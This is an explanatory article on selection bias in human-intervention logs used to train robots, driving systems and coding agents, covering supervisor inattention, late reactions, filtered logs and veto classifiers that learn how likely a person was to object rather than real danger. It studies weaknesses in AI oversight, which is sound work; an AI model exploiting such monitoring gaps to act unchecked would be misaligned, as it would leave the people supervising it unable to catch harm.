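# Selection bias in which dangerous states human interventions ever cover

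## How human interventions become training data

Developers of AI systems that act on their own, from delivery robots to coding assistants, usually allow a person to stop the system. Records of these interventions have become valued training data because each one captures a moment when a person objected to what the system was doing or was about to do. But the sample is lopsided, because a record exists only if the system got into trouble, somebody was watching, and that person recognized the danger in time. Statisticians call the resulting error selection bias. Human supervision samples unevenly from all the dangers an AI system could run into, so conclusions about those dangers as a whole go wrong.

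Coco Robotics runs a large fleet of robots that deliver takeaway food along city pavements. Remote operators monitor the robots during deliveries and step in when one meets a situation it cannot resolve, and the company wants to train on every such episode, according to *Scaling Physical AI for Sidewalk Autonomy* by its chief AI scientist, Zhou (2025). Other fleets work in much the same way. Fieldwork in *Is Robot Labor Labor?* (2026) found a good deal of human monitoring and street-level help behind delivery robots that their makers present as autonomous. Often one operator watches several robots at once, either by following a screen full of camera feeds or by waiting for an alert (Zhou, Hong and Porfirio, 2026, *Attune*).

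The *agent* is the AI system that acts, which here is the software that steers the robot. The operator is the *supervisor*. A *state* is the agent's situation and surroundings at a given moment, including its speed, its place on the pavement, a pedestrian two metres ahead, and a scooter lying across the way. The agent's *policy* is the rule that picks an action for each state, usually a trained neural network that turns camera images into steering commands. A *hazard* is a kind of situation in which some action the agent might take would cause serious harm. A kerb with traffic beyond it is a hazard even if the robot rolls past it correctly a thousand times, because one of the available actions would steer it into the traffic.

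The last basic term is *state visitation*, how often a given policy brings the agent into each state. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π*0.6*, from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, give the standard expression for the probability of a whole run. Slightly simplified, it reads:

P(run) = P(s₀) × π(a₀ | s₀) × P(s₁ | s₀, a₀) × π(a₁ | s₁) × P(s₂ | s₁, a₁) × …

Here s₀ is the starting state, π(a | s) is the chance that the policy π picks action a in state s, and P(s₁ | s₀, a₀) is the chance that the world then moves to state s₁. The policy affects every step. A cautious policy that keeps to the building side of the pavement will hardly ever produce states at the kerb. If we retrain it to hurry, kerb states become common, even though the street has not changed.

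### Blocking, stopping and taking over

An *intervention* occurs when a supervisor blocks the agent's action, stops it, or takes control. The logged data depend on which of these the supervisor did.

Blocking happens before the agent acts. The agent proposes an action, and a person allows or refuses it. For example, Anthropic's coding agent by default asked for approval before it ran a command or changed a file, according to the company's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) turned these decisions into training data in *Trial without Error*, using agents that played Atari games. For every step of play that a person watched, they stored the state, the action the agent proposed, and a yes/no label for whether the person blocked it. A safe action replaces each blocked one, so the harm never occurs, and the log records the person's judgement that it would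 have.

With an emergency stop, the agent has already acted. In *LaND*, Kahn, Abbeel and Levine (2020) sent a small wheeled robot along pavements while a person walked nearby with a remote control. The person switched off the robot's autonomy whenever it hit an obstacle or strayed into the street or a driveway, or was about to. Every half metre, they saved the camera image, the steering command and whether autonomy was on or off. Six hours and 17.4 km of driving gave 34,800 entries and 1,926 stops, an average of one stop every nine metres. After each stop, the person drove the robot back onto the pavement, but the method doesn't use that driving. The stop therefore records that something was wrong, but not what the robot should have done.

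When a driver takes the wheel from the driving software in *Improving While Deployed* (Ren, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), the car saves the 30 seconds before and after, including the sensor data, the path the software had planned and the path the driver took instead. Driving in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai produced 11,162 usable segments. *From Imitation to Alignment* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does the same for a food-delivery robot, storing the operator's correction as the preferred action and the robot's own choice as the rejected one. The fleet of 281 robots supplied about 19.4 million frames of ordinary remote-controlled driving but only about 13,000 frames of corrections, fewer than one for every thousand.

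Blocking and taking over can overlap. In *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (2026), the operator sees a preview of the robot's next motion overlaid on the real workspace and can take over before the motion starts. The log then pairs the robot's unexecuted plan with the human action that replaced it.

Developers then filter the data they have collected, sometimes in ways that remove records of danger. Gu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Training in Deployment*, train two-armed robots on jobs such as folding towels. They store each action and whether the human or the policy produced it, but they keep only the runs that an operator has confirmed as successful and discard those that failed, timed out or ended in a stop. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), which covers up to 96 robots, has a preparatory stage with a similar rule. It keeps only successful runs, uses only the stretches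 under human control as examples to copy, and drops the first moments of each stretch because people hesitate at the handover. These choices are sensible for teaching a robot to fold towels, but they delete the emergency stops, which are probably the records closest to actual harm.

A logged intervention records a person's decision to step in, and people step in for many reasons. Of the raw takeovers in Ren and colleagues' data, 35.8% concerned navigation, such as a missed right turn, 33.5% concerned lane changes, and 22.3% concerned obstacle avoidance. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people supervising simulated robots tended to intervene when progress stalled, and their corrections beat the robot's own action in only 51.8–69.9% of cases. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues, 2026), 20 people worked alongside a web-browsing agent over 400 logged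 sessions. Some of their interventions fixed mistakes, while others expressed a preference the user had never stated or helped the agent past a difficult page. The log is therefore at best a noisy record of danger.

### Replacing the supervisor, or retraining the agent

One use of the log is to save labour by training a *veto model*, a classifier that learns from past interventions to block dangerous actions in the supervisor's place. Saunders and colleagues point out that nobody can watch an agent through 100 million steps of training, so in their scheme a person watches only until the classifier does well on examples held out of its training. In recent robotics work, *UniIntervene++* (2026) similarly uses a learned model to decide when to intervene, what correction to make and when to give control back, keeping the human only as a backstop.

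Software agents are now moving from human approval to veto models, though these models do not always learn from live interventions. In August 2026 Anthropic replaced approval prompts with an automatic classifier for most Claude Code subscribers. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives as one reason that users approved 97% of the prompts, many of them probably by reflex. Those answers would make poor training data. *Learning When and How to Intervene* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a small model trained to allow, redirect or pause each step of a coding agent. Most of its training labels came from another AI model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which followed human guidelines. Human auditors rejected a quarter of the interventions GPT-5.5 proposed.

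The other use is to change the agent itself. An *intervention-trained policy* learns to avoid interventions, to imitate the supervisor's corrections, or both. Kahn and colleagues trained a network for avoidance. It predicts how likely a stop is, given a camera image and a series of steering commands, and the robot follows the series with the lowest predicted risk. The driving model in *TakeAD* (2025) first copies expert takeovers, then goes through preference training, which raises the probability of the expert's action relative to the model's own. He and colleagues report that preference training reduced the share of distance their delivery robot drove under human takeover on real pavements by 40%, from 2.0% to 1.2%. Physical Intelligence trains on a mix of takeovers, demonstrations and the robot's unaided attempts, for jobs including laundry folding and espresso making.

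Intervention data are useful to developers because they come from the awkward positions a half-trained policy gets itself into, which rarely appear in ordinary demonstrations by a competent person. *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026), a survey of robot training data, cites clothes-folding experiments in which extra expert demonstrations helped less and less, while interventions at the policy's own failures kept helping. Despite the sample's flaws, it is an efficient way to fix the failures it includes.

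### What a good test score vouches for

A classifier, here a neural network, learns from examples that each contain a state, an action and a label, "blocked" or "not blocked". The network estimates the probability p that the label is "blocked", and a formula called the loss measures how far p is from the actual label. The usual loss is −log p when the label is "blocked" and −log(1 − p) when it is not. If a supervisor blocked the action and the network gave 0.9, the loss is about 0.1; if it gave 0.1, the loss is about 2.3. Training shifts the network's internal numbers, often millions of them, slightly in whichever direction lowers the loss, and repeats this over the whole log many times. The developer then sets a threshold and blocks every action whose p exceeds it. A lower threshold catches more dangerous actions but also stops more harmless ones.

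The network learns whatever patterns separate the two labels in its training examples, without anyone writing a rule that kerbs are dangerous. These patterns tend to work well where the examples are dense. In a situation unlike any of the examples, the network still outputs a number, but its training gives no reason to expect that number to be accurate.

Developers measure how good the classifier is by testing it on examples they kept out of training. Consecutive steps of one web session are nearly copies of each other, so Guo and colleagues assign whole sessions to either the training or the test set. If the test examples come at random from the same source as the cases the classifier will face later, the error rate on the test estimates the later error rate, and with a thousand independent examples the estimate will usually be right to within about three percentage points. The source, together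 with how often it yields each kind of example, is called a distribution. The *training distribution* is the one behind the training examples, and the *test distribution* is the one behind the test examples. The guarantee holds only if the test distribution matches what the agent meets in use. When He and colleagues test their robot in simulation, the test scenes are new but come from the same distribution as the intervention data, so the results are evidence only about pavements of that type.

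Zhao and colleagues' results give an idea of how much performance can drop on unfamiliar data. The larger of their two models scored 82 out of 100 on test examples built the same way as its training data (the measure, macro-F1, is the average of how reliably the model gets each possible decision right). It scored 65 on R-Judge, an outside benchmark that involves sorting program-related agent runs into safe and unsafe. Some of that drop must come from the change of task, so it doesn't cleanly measure the effect of an unfamiliar distribution, but the first score alone would still have led people to expect too much.

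Developers normally cut the test set from the same log of interventions as the training set, so a hazard missing from the log is missing from both. *Coverage* is the share of hazards that appear in the intervention data, weighted by how often the agent will meet each one in use. Suppose a delivery robot will meet kerb drops 60 times in a year, fallen scooters 30 times and tram tracks 10 times, but its log has interventions only at kerbs and scooters. Coverage is then 90%. The test set has no tram tracks, so whether a veto model would let the robot stop on the rails doesn't affect its score.

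A log's coverage can also fall without the log changing, when the robot starts to meet new dangers. *Coco's new delivery robot is hitting the streets* (Jones, 2026) reports that Coco's newest robot operates without relying on remote drivers and can leave the pavement for streets and bike lanes, where it travels at up to 13 miles an hour. Interventions from pavement deliveries can contain very little about a van overtaking too close, and if fewer people are watching, fewer new interventions will be logged to fill the gap. Which dangers never get into the log, and what do a veto model and a retrained policy do when they meet one?

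## When a dangerous state gets a label

The three conditions for recording an intervention combine into a short formula. If a *label* is a mark in the log showing that a person objected, the number of labels to expect for any one hazard is a product:

expected labels = N × w × r

N is the number of encounters, w is the probability that the supervisor is watching during an encounter, and r is the probability that a supervisor who is watching recognizes the danger in time. An encounter means that the agent has reached the hazard and is about to do the wrong thing. A robot that stops at a kerb on its own doesn't count, because nobody needs to step in and the missing label does no harm.

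Recognizing a danger "in time" means winning a race. The supervisor has to see the danger, judge that the agent will not deal with it, and act, all before the harm is past preventing:

r = P(t_see + t_judge + t_act < t_harm)

P stands for probability, and timing starts when the danger arises. For a remote operator, t_see includes the video delay, and t_act includes the robot's stopping time. If a danger gives no visible sign, t_see is longer than any t_harm and r is zero, however careful the supervisor is.

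This example applies the formula to 1,000 hours of work by a pavement delivery robot, using invented but plausible numbers.

| Hazard | Encounters (N) | Watching (w) | Recognized in time (r) | Expected labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kerb drop | 200 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 171 |
| Child stepping out between cars | 4 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1.08 |
| Slippery metal cover | 40 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 1.8 |
| Glass door at night | 30 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 2.4 |
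| Level crossing | 0 | – | – | 0 |

By day an operator has the robot on screen nine-tenths of the time, and a kerb drop is easy to see coming, so the log records an intervention in 171 of the 200 cases. When a child steps out between parked cars, operators have about a second to react, and they do so three times in ten. A wet metal cover is hard to spot because it looks much like a dry one on camera. The robot approaches glass doors at night, when one operator covers so many robots that this one is on screen only a tenth of the time. The log has no interventions on railways because the delivery area doesn't contain one.

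Kerbs make up 73% of the encounters and 97% of the labels. About 98 of the 274 encounters, or 36%, get no label, and most of those stay in the log as apparently safe driving. Nobody was watching in about 51 of the 98, and in the other 46 or so somebody was watching but missed the danger, mostly at the metal covers. The level crossing is in neither the encounters nor the labels because the robot never meets it.

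These figures are averages, so a hazard with a small average will often get no labels at all. If children step out at random at the rate in the table, the chance that 1,000 hours produce no child labels is e^(−1.08), or about 34%. Driving for longer does not change the proportions. The robot would need roughly 93,000 hours to collect 100 labels for children, and by then the log would hold nearly 16,000 labels for kerbs and still none for level crossings. Closer supervision helps with some hazards and barely helps with others. If the company staffed its nights as well as its days, the labels for glass doors would rise from 2.4 to 21.6, whereas perfect attention at the metal covers would raise theirs only from 1.8 to 2.

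A developer normally sees only the last column. Two labels for glass doors could come from two encounters, both caught, or from thirty encounters that people rarely watched, and the log would look the same either way. Correcting the skew by reweighting the log therefore requires getting w and r from another source.

### Where the agent goes

The choice of routes determines much of N. In *Disengagement Analysis and Field Tests*, Seegert, Oefinger and colleagues (2026) at the Technical University of Munich ran a Volkswagen van on Autoware, an open-source driving system, and examined every time a person had to take over. The van made 26 trips over four consecutive days in September 2025, all in daytime, in sun, cloud or light rain. Each trip followed the same suburban route of at most 9.9 km, which included town streets, country roads, a stretch of highway, 13 traffic lights, two roundabouts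 and a single left turn across oncoming traffic. Snow, darkness and every junction elsewhere in the city have N = 0 in this log, and another hundred trips like these would not change that. Seegert and colleagues acknowledge that the fixed route limits how far their results generalize.

Such a log also covers some situations far more often than others. The van passed 316 traffic lights and needed a person's help with the signal at four of them. It faced the left turn across traffic at most about once a trip, and on one of those trips a bus hid an oncoming car until the van could no longer brake in time. Four failures in 316 give a developer a usable estimate of the failure rate, but one failure in two dozen attempts could reflect a true rate of 1% or 20%.

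Commercial fleets repeat the same routes on a larger scale. Uber's self-driving division had sent its test cars round one route in Tempe, Arizona, about 50,000 times before one of them killed a pedestrian there in March 2018, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The route was one of five in the Tempe area, and the software would drive only on streets that the company had already mapped. This is a sensible precaution for a test programme, but it means the cars encounter whatever a few streets happen to contain an enormous number of times.

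An encounter also counts only if it happens during supervision. William Saunders, whose Atari experiments trained a classifier to take over from the human, raised this problem with his own method in *Q&A with William Saunders* (2020). An agent may not try some actions or reach some situations until late in training. If the person has left by then, those encounters have w = 0. The supervisor must either stay for the whole of training or have some way to detect that the agent is in a new situation and come back. In the robot's case, suppose the company watches closely for the first 1,000 hours and then relaxes. If a railway line enters the delivery area in hour 1,400, the log will not show that it is dangerous.

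### Whether anyone is looking

The Tempe crash is the best-documented case of a supervisor who was present but not watching. At 9:58 p.m., a woman was pushing a bicycle across a four-lane road, away from any crosswalk, as an Uber test car approached at about 44 mph under software control. The car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software then classified her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and discarded her track each time the classification changed, so it never predicted that she would walk into the car's lane. It detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Because Uber's engineers had worried about false alarms, the software then delayed braking for one second to let the human operator take over.

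The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. NTSB investigators found from the cabin video that she looked down towards the phone for 34% of the 31.5 minutes the car was moving on public roads. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times. She looked up about one second before impact and turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before it. On the previous lap, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the same stretch of road, long enough for a car at 44 mph to travel half a kilometre.

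Her w for that trip was at most about 0.66, and an ordinary intervention log would not have shown it. Uber could have found out from the cameras that supplied the investigators' figures, which were in all its test cars, but supervisors told the NTSB that they rarely reviewed the recordings. About five months earlier, Uber had also cut the number of operators per car from two to one, which removed the person most likely to notice that the other had stopped looking.

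The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the crash, but it also described long visual distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency of people to monitor a machine less closely when it seldom fails. It cited research from air traffic control, industrial monitoring and other settings showing that people are worse at detecting failures when failures are rare. The operator had completed this route 73 times with the software driving.

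In the formula, w is therefore liable to fall as the agent improves. Suppose better software halves the number of dangerous encounters, and the quieter ride lowers w from 0.9 to 0.6. The number of labels then falls to a third of what it was, while the number of dangerous encounters falls only to half. A developer who measures progress by the drop in labels will overestimate it.

Coding agents offer a larger body of evidence, since the software logs what its users do. The 97% approval rate for permission prompts in Claude Code covers only prompts that users saw, and many users have arranged not to see them. Anthropic reported that, as of June 2026, a quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts switched off, and about half of active users of the command-line version had written a standing rule that lets some commands run without asking. Most of those rules were broad enough to allow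 practically anything. When a command runs under such a rule, no one will block it beforehand.

Users also loosen their supervision as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run on full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and that this share passed 40% by 750 sessions. Over the same span, interruptions rose from 5% of turns, among people with around ten sessions, to about 9%. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.) Anthropic interprets the two trends as a change of strategy, from checking each step to letting the agent work and stepping in when something looks wrong.

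That reading is plausible, and it is better news than the Tempe case, but it still changes which dangers get labels. Unlike a refusal at the prompt, an interruption comes partway through, so it can stop an agent that has spent ten minutes doing the wrong thing but not a single command that deletes a folder in half a second. The reasons for interrupting suggest the same thing. Claude sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions for Anthropic, and the five reasons listed were supplying missing context or corrections (32%), the agent being slow or excessive (17%), having had enough help already (7%), wanting to take the next step personally (7%) and a change of requirements (5%). None of these categories is about danger, though some of the corrections will have prevented damage.

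People also supervise agents less on harder tasks. Anthropic looked at individual actions by agents that other companies had built on its models, and found some form of human involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but only 67% on the most complex, such as writing a compiler. A likely reason is that people don't want to approve hundreds of steps one at a time. If complex tasks hold the less familiar dangers, w is lowest where additional log entries would be most useful.

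Code reviewers, whose job is to inspect, show the same drift. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who each reviewed at least ten changes that coding agents had proposed to public software projects, for a total of 11,429 reviews. They compared the first tenth of each person's reviews with the last tenth. The share approved rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, while the share in which the reviewer asked for changes, the closest measure here to an intervention, fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Comments on specific lines also fell, from 1.01 to 0.79 per review.

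The agents may have improved during 2025, which would justify the higher approval rates. Yu and colleagues concede that they had no direct measure of code quality. As evidence of habituation, they note that the people whose approval rates rose most also had the largest drop in comments. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the same months, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general. This evidence leans towards declining scrutiny but does not settle the question, because a reviewer with good reason to trust an agent might also comment less. In the formula, either N or w fell. Either would reduce the number of objections, so we cannot tell which fell from a record that contains only objections.

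### Seeing, judging and acting before the harm

Even a supervisor who is watching the screen closely may not stop the robot in time. Suppose the delivery robot travels at 2 metres a second and a child steps out 3 metres ahead, so contact is 1.5 seconds away. If the video reaches the operator 0.3 seconds late, and the stop command and braking take another 0.5 seconds, the operator has 0.7 seconds to notice the child and decide. Some will manage it, which is why the table gives r = 0.3 and not zero.

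*Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) cites earlier research in which drivers took 1.9 to 25.7 seconds to resume control in non-urgent situations. People are faster in an emergency, so these times cannot be compared directly with t_harm. The wide range still shows that one average reaction time is a poor basis for estimating r, which depends on how many people fall in the slow tail.

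In the Tempe crash, the NTSB calculated that the car, travelling at 44 mph, needed 2.1 seconds to stop with full braking. A driver coming out of the bend before the crash site would have had the pedestrian in normal view from 3.9 seconds before impact. After subtracting the braking time, and allowing for the chance that an alert driver would have spotted her earlier, on the bend, the investigators concluded that an attentive operator had between 2 and 4 seconds to see her and start to respond, which they judged was probably enough. So r was fairly high for this hazard, and the failure lay in w. If the pedestrian had been two seconds closer when she came into view, it would have made little difference where the operator was looking.

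The turn of the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact switched the software off, so the car's data contain an intervention. At 39 mph, the car was then about 35 centimetres from the woman. A training set built directly from this entry would label a state as dangerous when it was too late for any action to help, and would leave the preceding five seconds unlabelled, although braking then would have saved her.

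Ordinary takeovers show a milder form of the same lag. Wang and Zhou collected 16,446 of them from 364 drivers whose cars had systems that steer and hold speed under the driver's supervision. Each recording runs from ten seconds before the system switched off to ten seconds after. In 2,031 cases the car was closing on the vehicle ahead when the system switched off. In 78.5% of these, the minimum *time to collision*, the gap divided by the closing speed, was lower in the five seconds after the takeover than in the five seconds before. When the driver braked, the average time to collision reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after the system switched off. Because the danger keeps growing briefly after the driver acts, an intervention one second before the point of no return is already late.

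Wang and Zhou also give some indication of what drivers react to. They fitted a standard model of human braking to the drivers' behaviour after takeover, then used it to simulate how a person would have driven in the second before takeover. They compared the real and simulated values of the closing speed divided by the gap, which governs how fast the vehicle ahead appears to grow. For a car closing at 2 metres a second on a gap of 20 metres, this value is 0.1 per second. For every 0.01 by which the real value exceeded the simulated one, the odds that the system would disengage in the next quarter of a second were about 20% higher. Adding this difference improved prediction only slightly, from 0.756 to 0.765 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Still, the result fits the idea that people step in when a danger visibly grows faster than they would have let it.

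Many hazards give no visible warning before they cause harm. A wet metal cover looks the same at ten metres as at one, so the operator has nothing to react to until the robot is already sliding. Other harms develop so slowly that no single moment prompts a judgement. A coding agent that weakens a test today may cause a failure next month. The time until harm (t_harm) is long in that case, but the time until someone can see the problem (t_see) is even longer. If anyone ever objects, they will label the state where the trouble surfaced, not the one where it began.

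An approval prompt should remove the race, because the command waits until the person answers. To test how much this helps, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for what they understood to be a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Testers had unlimited time to answer, so the failures came from not reading the command or not judging it to be dangerous. The experiment cannot separate these causes, so it measures only the product w × r in the formula.

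The figure should be discounted a little because the testers worked in a mock environment with nothing of their own at stake, and Anthropic published the result to support its switch to an automatic classifier. Developers guarding their own files may well do better. But these caveats less easily explain the decline within a session, which skews the log against commands that come late. If dangerous commands are three times as likely to draw a refusal at the start of a session as after fifty prompts, then those that tend to come at the end of a job, such as deploying the result or deleting temporary files, will have about a third of the labels they should have relative to those that come first.

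### What logs of takeovers contain

The formula leaves out interventions that have nothing to do with danger, which are common in driving. Of Wang and Zhou's 16,446 takeovers, 60% happened during turns (4,192), at red lights, stop signs or similar (3,090), or during lane changes (2,581). Some of these were real hazards, since a car that does not respond to red lights will run one unless somebody brakes. But every driver knows about these hazards and sees them from a long way off, so w and r are both close to 1, and like the robot's kerbs they outnumber the rest.

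Wang and Zhou used nine indicators to look for dangerous cases among 5,781 takeovers in which the car was moving faster than 3 metres a second. Each indicator applies only where the sensors gave a usable reading, so the totals differ from one indicator to another.

| Indicator around the takeover | Takeovers that met it | Share |
|---|---|---|
| More than 0.85 m from the centre of the lane | 253 of 4,014 | 6.3% |
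| Less than 1 s from crossing a lane line | 151 of 3,820 | 4.0% |
| Less than 2 s from collision with the vehicle ahead | 142 of 3,662 | 3.9% |
| Total acceleration above half the force of gravity | 148 of 5,526 | 2.7% |
| Braking harder than 5 m/s² | 85 of 5,781 | 1.5% |
| Sharpest one-second falls in time to collision | 54 of 2,655 | 2.0% |
| Most abrupt changes in braking or acceleration | 116 of 5,781 | 2.0% |
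| Most abrupt changes in the rate of turn | 111 of 5,521 | 2.0% |
| Fastest movements of the steering wheel | 116 of 5,781 | 2.0% |

The last four rows don't measure how common danger is, because Wang and Zhou set those thresholds to pick out the most extreme 2% of the sample. Such thresholds would flag 2% even in a log of calm driving. The first five rows use fixed thresholds, each of which flags between one in seventy and one in sixteen takeovers.

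Some of the more than nine in ten takeovers that crossed no threshold may still have been necessary. Eight of the nine indicators use only data from the takeover onwards, and a driver who acts early enough keeps the car well clear of every threshold, so better supervision makes the record look less dangerous. All nine also concern only the vehicle ahead, the lane markings or the car's own motion, so none would flag a takeover in which the driver slowed in good time for a cyclist at the roadside.

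Reviewers then watched the video and assigned causes to 749 safety-critical cases, sometimes more than one per case. The most common was rapid closing on a vehicle ahead, with 323 cases (43.1%), followed by sharp bends (122, or 16.3%), a large or very close vehicle alongside (107, 14.3%), another vehicle cutting in (82, 10.9%), merging or changing lane layouts (69, 9.2%) and faint lane markings (58, 7.7%). Less common causes were oncoming traffic (29, 3.9%), swaying within the lane (20, 2.7%), warning signs (16, 2.1%) and bumps in the road (14, 1.9%). Another 30 cases (4.0%) were labeled "other". The list has no category for pedestrians, cyclists or animals. That may only reflect where people use these systems, but a veto model trained on these cases would learn almost nothing about pedestrians.

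In 97 of the rapid-closing cases, the vehicle ahead is clearly visible in the video, but in the car's recorded signals it is missing, late or inconsistent with the video. The driver was right to brake, and the state is labeled, but in training data that uses only the recorded signals, the driver appears to brake hard for an empty road.

The labelling is imprecise. In a blind check, reviewers sorted 325 of the clips a second time into broad groups, such as turning, changing lane and stopping at a signal, and agreed with the original label in 79.4% of cases. Corrected for chance agreement, that is 0.53 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It is harder to agree on whether a takeover was *necessary* than on these fairly concrete categories.

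Seegert and colleagues tried to answer that question for the Autoware van with a much smaller log of 30 takeovers in 236 km, about one every 8 km. After each takeover, an expert reviewed the data and assigned one of five grades. A critical safety failure means an accident was highly probable without the intervention. In a precautionary case, the van was misbehaving but would probably have recovered. The other grades cover traffic violations with no immediate danger, deadlocks in which the van had stopped safely and could not find a way on, and false positives, in which the van was doing nothing wrong.

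Six of the 30 interventions were false positives. In five of them, the safety driver took over as the van approached an object it had detected, and in the sixth, as it approached a stop line at a traffic light. In six more, the van stayed behind stationary cars blocking the lane because it could not tell a queue from a row of parked vehicles. Nobody was in danger in at least these 12 cases. The serious cases included eight in which the software lost track of something it had already detected. In one of these, the van began to accelerate towards a bus that was still in front of it. In two other serious cases, the link between the computer and the vehicle failed mid-turn and the van nearly left the road.

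One expert's opinion of what a van would have done is weak evidence, and Seegert and colleagues acknowledge that the grades are subjective. The driver also had much less information than the expert and no hindsight. A person who has watched the van lose track of a bus has good reason to brake when it next approaches an obstacle, whatever the computer's records later show. The false positives still matter to anyone who trains on the log, because they have the same label as the near-collisions. At this rate, one label in five would train a veto model to block something safe.

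### Rules for what counts

Researchers also filter takeovers, much as robot developers discard failed runs. Seegert and colleagues left out planned exits, faults that arose before the software was engaged, and two entire trips on which they knew the van's laser-based object detection was not working. Each exclusion is reasonable for a study of how well the system drives, but the two discarded trips are the only record of how the van behaves without working object detection.

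Uber asked its operators to help sort hazardous events from harmless ones. When an operator took over, the tablet on the dashboard showed two icons for ten seconds, one marked "Critical" for a potentially hazardous situation and one marked "Autonomy" for odd behaviour without a hazard, according to the NTSB. Operators were to press one if they could, and to report to a supervisor once they had pulled over or finished the route. They had only ten seconds after taking over to tap a label, whereas the Munich expert classified events at leisure with the full data.

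Public reporting adds commercial pressure. California requires companies that test self-driving cars to report their disengagements every year, and Seegert and colleagues report that the published rates run from 0.0002 to 3 per mile. Some of that 15,000-fold range reflects real differences in ability and road difficulty, and some reflects what each company counts. Philip Koopman, an engineer who specializes in self-driving car safety and one of the critics Seegert and colleagues cite, argues that companies' reporting rules filter the record a second time. Suppose a company reports a takeover only if a later simulation shows that the car would have hit something. If a driver takes over beside a pedestrian and the simulation shows that the car would have missed by an inch, the company doesn't report the takeover.

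Koopman's criticism also applies to the driver's decision to take over. If investors and journalists rank companies by how rarely their drivers intervene, a company has a reason to prefer easy roads, which lowers N for difficult situations. It also has a reason to let its drivers know that they can leave borderline cases alone. He imagines a test car that runs a red light late at night with no one around. The driver knows the company wants few interventions, sees no cross traffic and lets the car continue. The driver recognized the error in time, but there is still no label. The formula has no term for a supervisor who sees the danger and decides not to act, so in practice such cases lower r.

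These examples are hypothetical, and Koopman does not claim to know how often such cases happen. A company's public reports also need not match its training data, since engineers can learn from takeovers the company never reports. The damage to a veto model depends on how the company uses the simulation test. If the company uses it only to choose what to report to the regulator, it still has clips like the pedestrian example, but if it uses the test to choose which clips to save, those clips are missing from the training data as well.

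## Near misses that leave no label

When a company deletes a clip of a near miss, it leaves a gap in its training data. A near miss that nobody reacted to does more damage, because it stays in the log as an example of safe behaviour. Most training methods divide a log by whether a person stepped in, and they treat every moment without an intervention as "safe", or at least "good enough".

### Silence as approval

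This assumption is explicit in Expert Intervention Learning, a method that Spencer and colleagues introduced in 2020. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues, 2026), a Porsche study, describes the method. The agent drives while a person supervises, and every state in which the person leaves the agent alone counts as good, because the agent is assumed to be driving well enough for the person to accept. Bad states begin shortly before the person takes over, because people react late, and end shortly before the person hands back control, because much of a recovery is also driving that nobody should copy. Training then reinforces what the agent did in the good states and discourages what it did in the bad ones.

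There is a decent case for treating the absence of an intervention as a sign that the state was acceptable. Moments without an intervention make up nearly all of any log (more than nine entries in ten for the pavement robot that Kahn and colleagues trained), and an agent that learned only from interventions would have little idea of what is acceptable. If an expert is watching closely and the dangers are easy to see, the absence of an intervention is good evidence. But Schwager and colleagues point out that such methods perform well only when an expert intervenes consistently, and ordinary drivers don't. In earlier research that they cite, drivers repeatedly took over in a few particular curves on their commute and left the system alone in similar ones. The drivers may have been content in those other curves, or they may just not have bothered to take over.

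Suppose a delivery robot passes a parked van at full speed, and a child runs out from behind it half a second later. The operator is looking at another robot's camera and doesn't intervene. Every state logged in those seconds is treated as good in training, so the retrained policy is a little more likely to pass parked vans at full speed.

For a veto model, we can work out exactly what silence teaches. Suppose the same kind of situation comes up many times and the supervisor blocks a fraction f of the actions. If the network outputs p each time, its average loss is

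−f log p − (1 − f) log(1 − p)

which is smallest when p = f. Training therefore pushes the network's output towards the fraction of such actions that people blocked. For an encounter in which the agent is about to do the wrong thing, that fraction is w × r, the chance that somebody is watching and reacts in time. A well-trained veto model estimates how likely a supervisor was to object, which can be very different from how dangerous the action is.

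For the invented delivery robot, this gives scores of 0.86 at kerbs and 0.045 at wet metal covers, although all of those encounters were dangerous. If the developer blocks actions that score above 0.5, the robot will drive onto the covers every time.

These false safe labels are worse than having no data on metal covers. The robot has never met a level crossing, so the log has no false safe labels for one, and the network's output there depends on what it learned elsewhere. Rails might look enough like a kerb to get a high score. At the metal covers, about 38 of the 40 encounters pull the score towards zero, and more driving adds safe and dangerous labels in the same proportion. To bring the score up to 0.5, the developer would have to add about 36 correct danger labels just to cancel out the false safe ones.

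### What a takeover hides

Needless interventions are harder to find than missed ones. When nobody objects to a dangerous action, harm sometimes follows and shows that the "safe" label was wrong. A needless intervention produces no such evidence. Suppose an operator stops the robot because a dog is running towards it, but the dog would have veered away. The robot is stationary and the dog is unhurt, just as they would be if the stop had prevented a collision. The operator gets no correction and may become more confident that stopping for dogs is necessary. Statisticians use the term *selective labels* for data like these, in which a human decision determines whether anyone observes the outcome.

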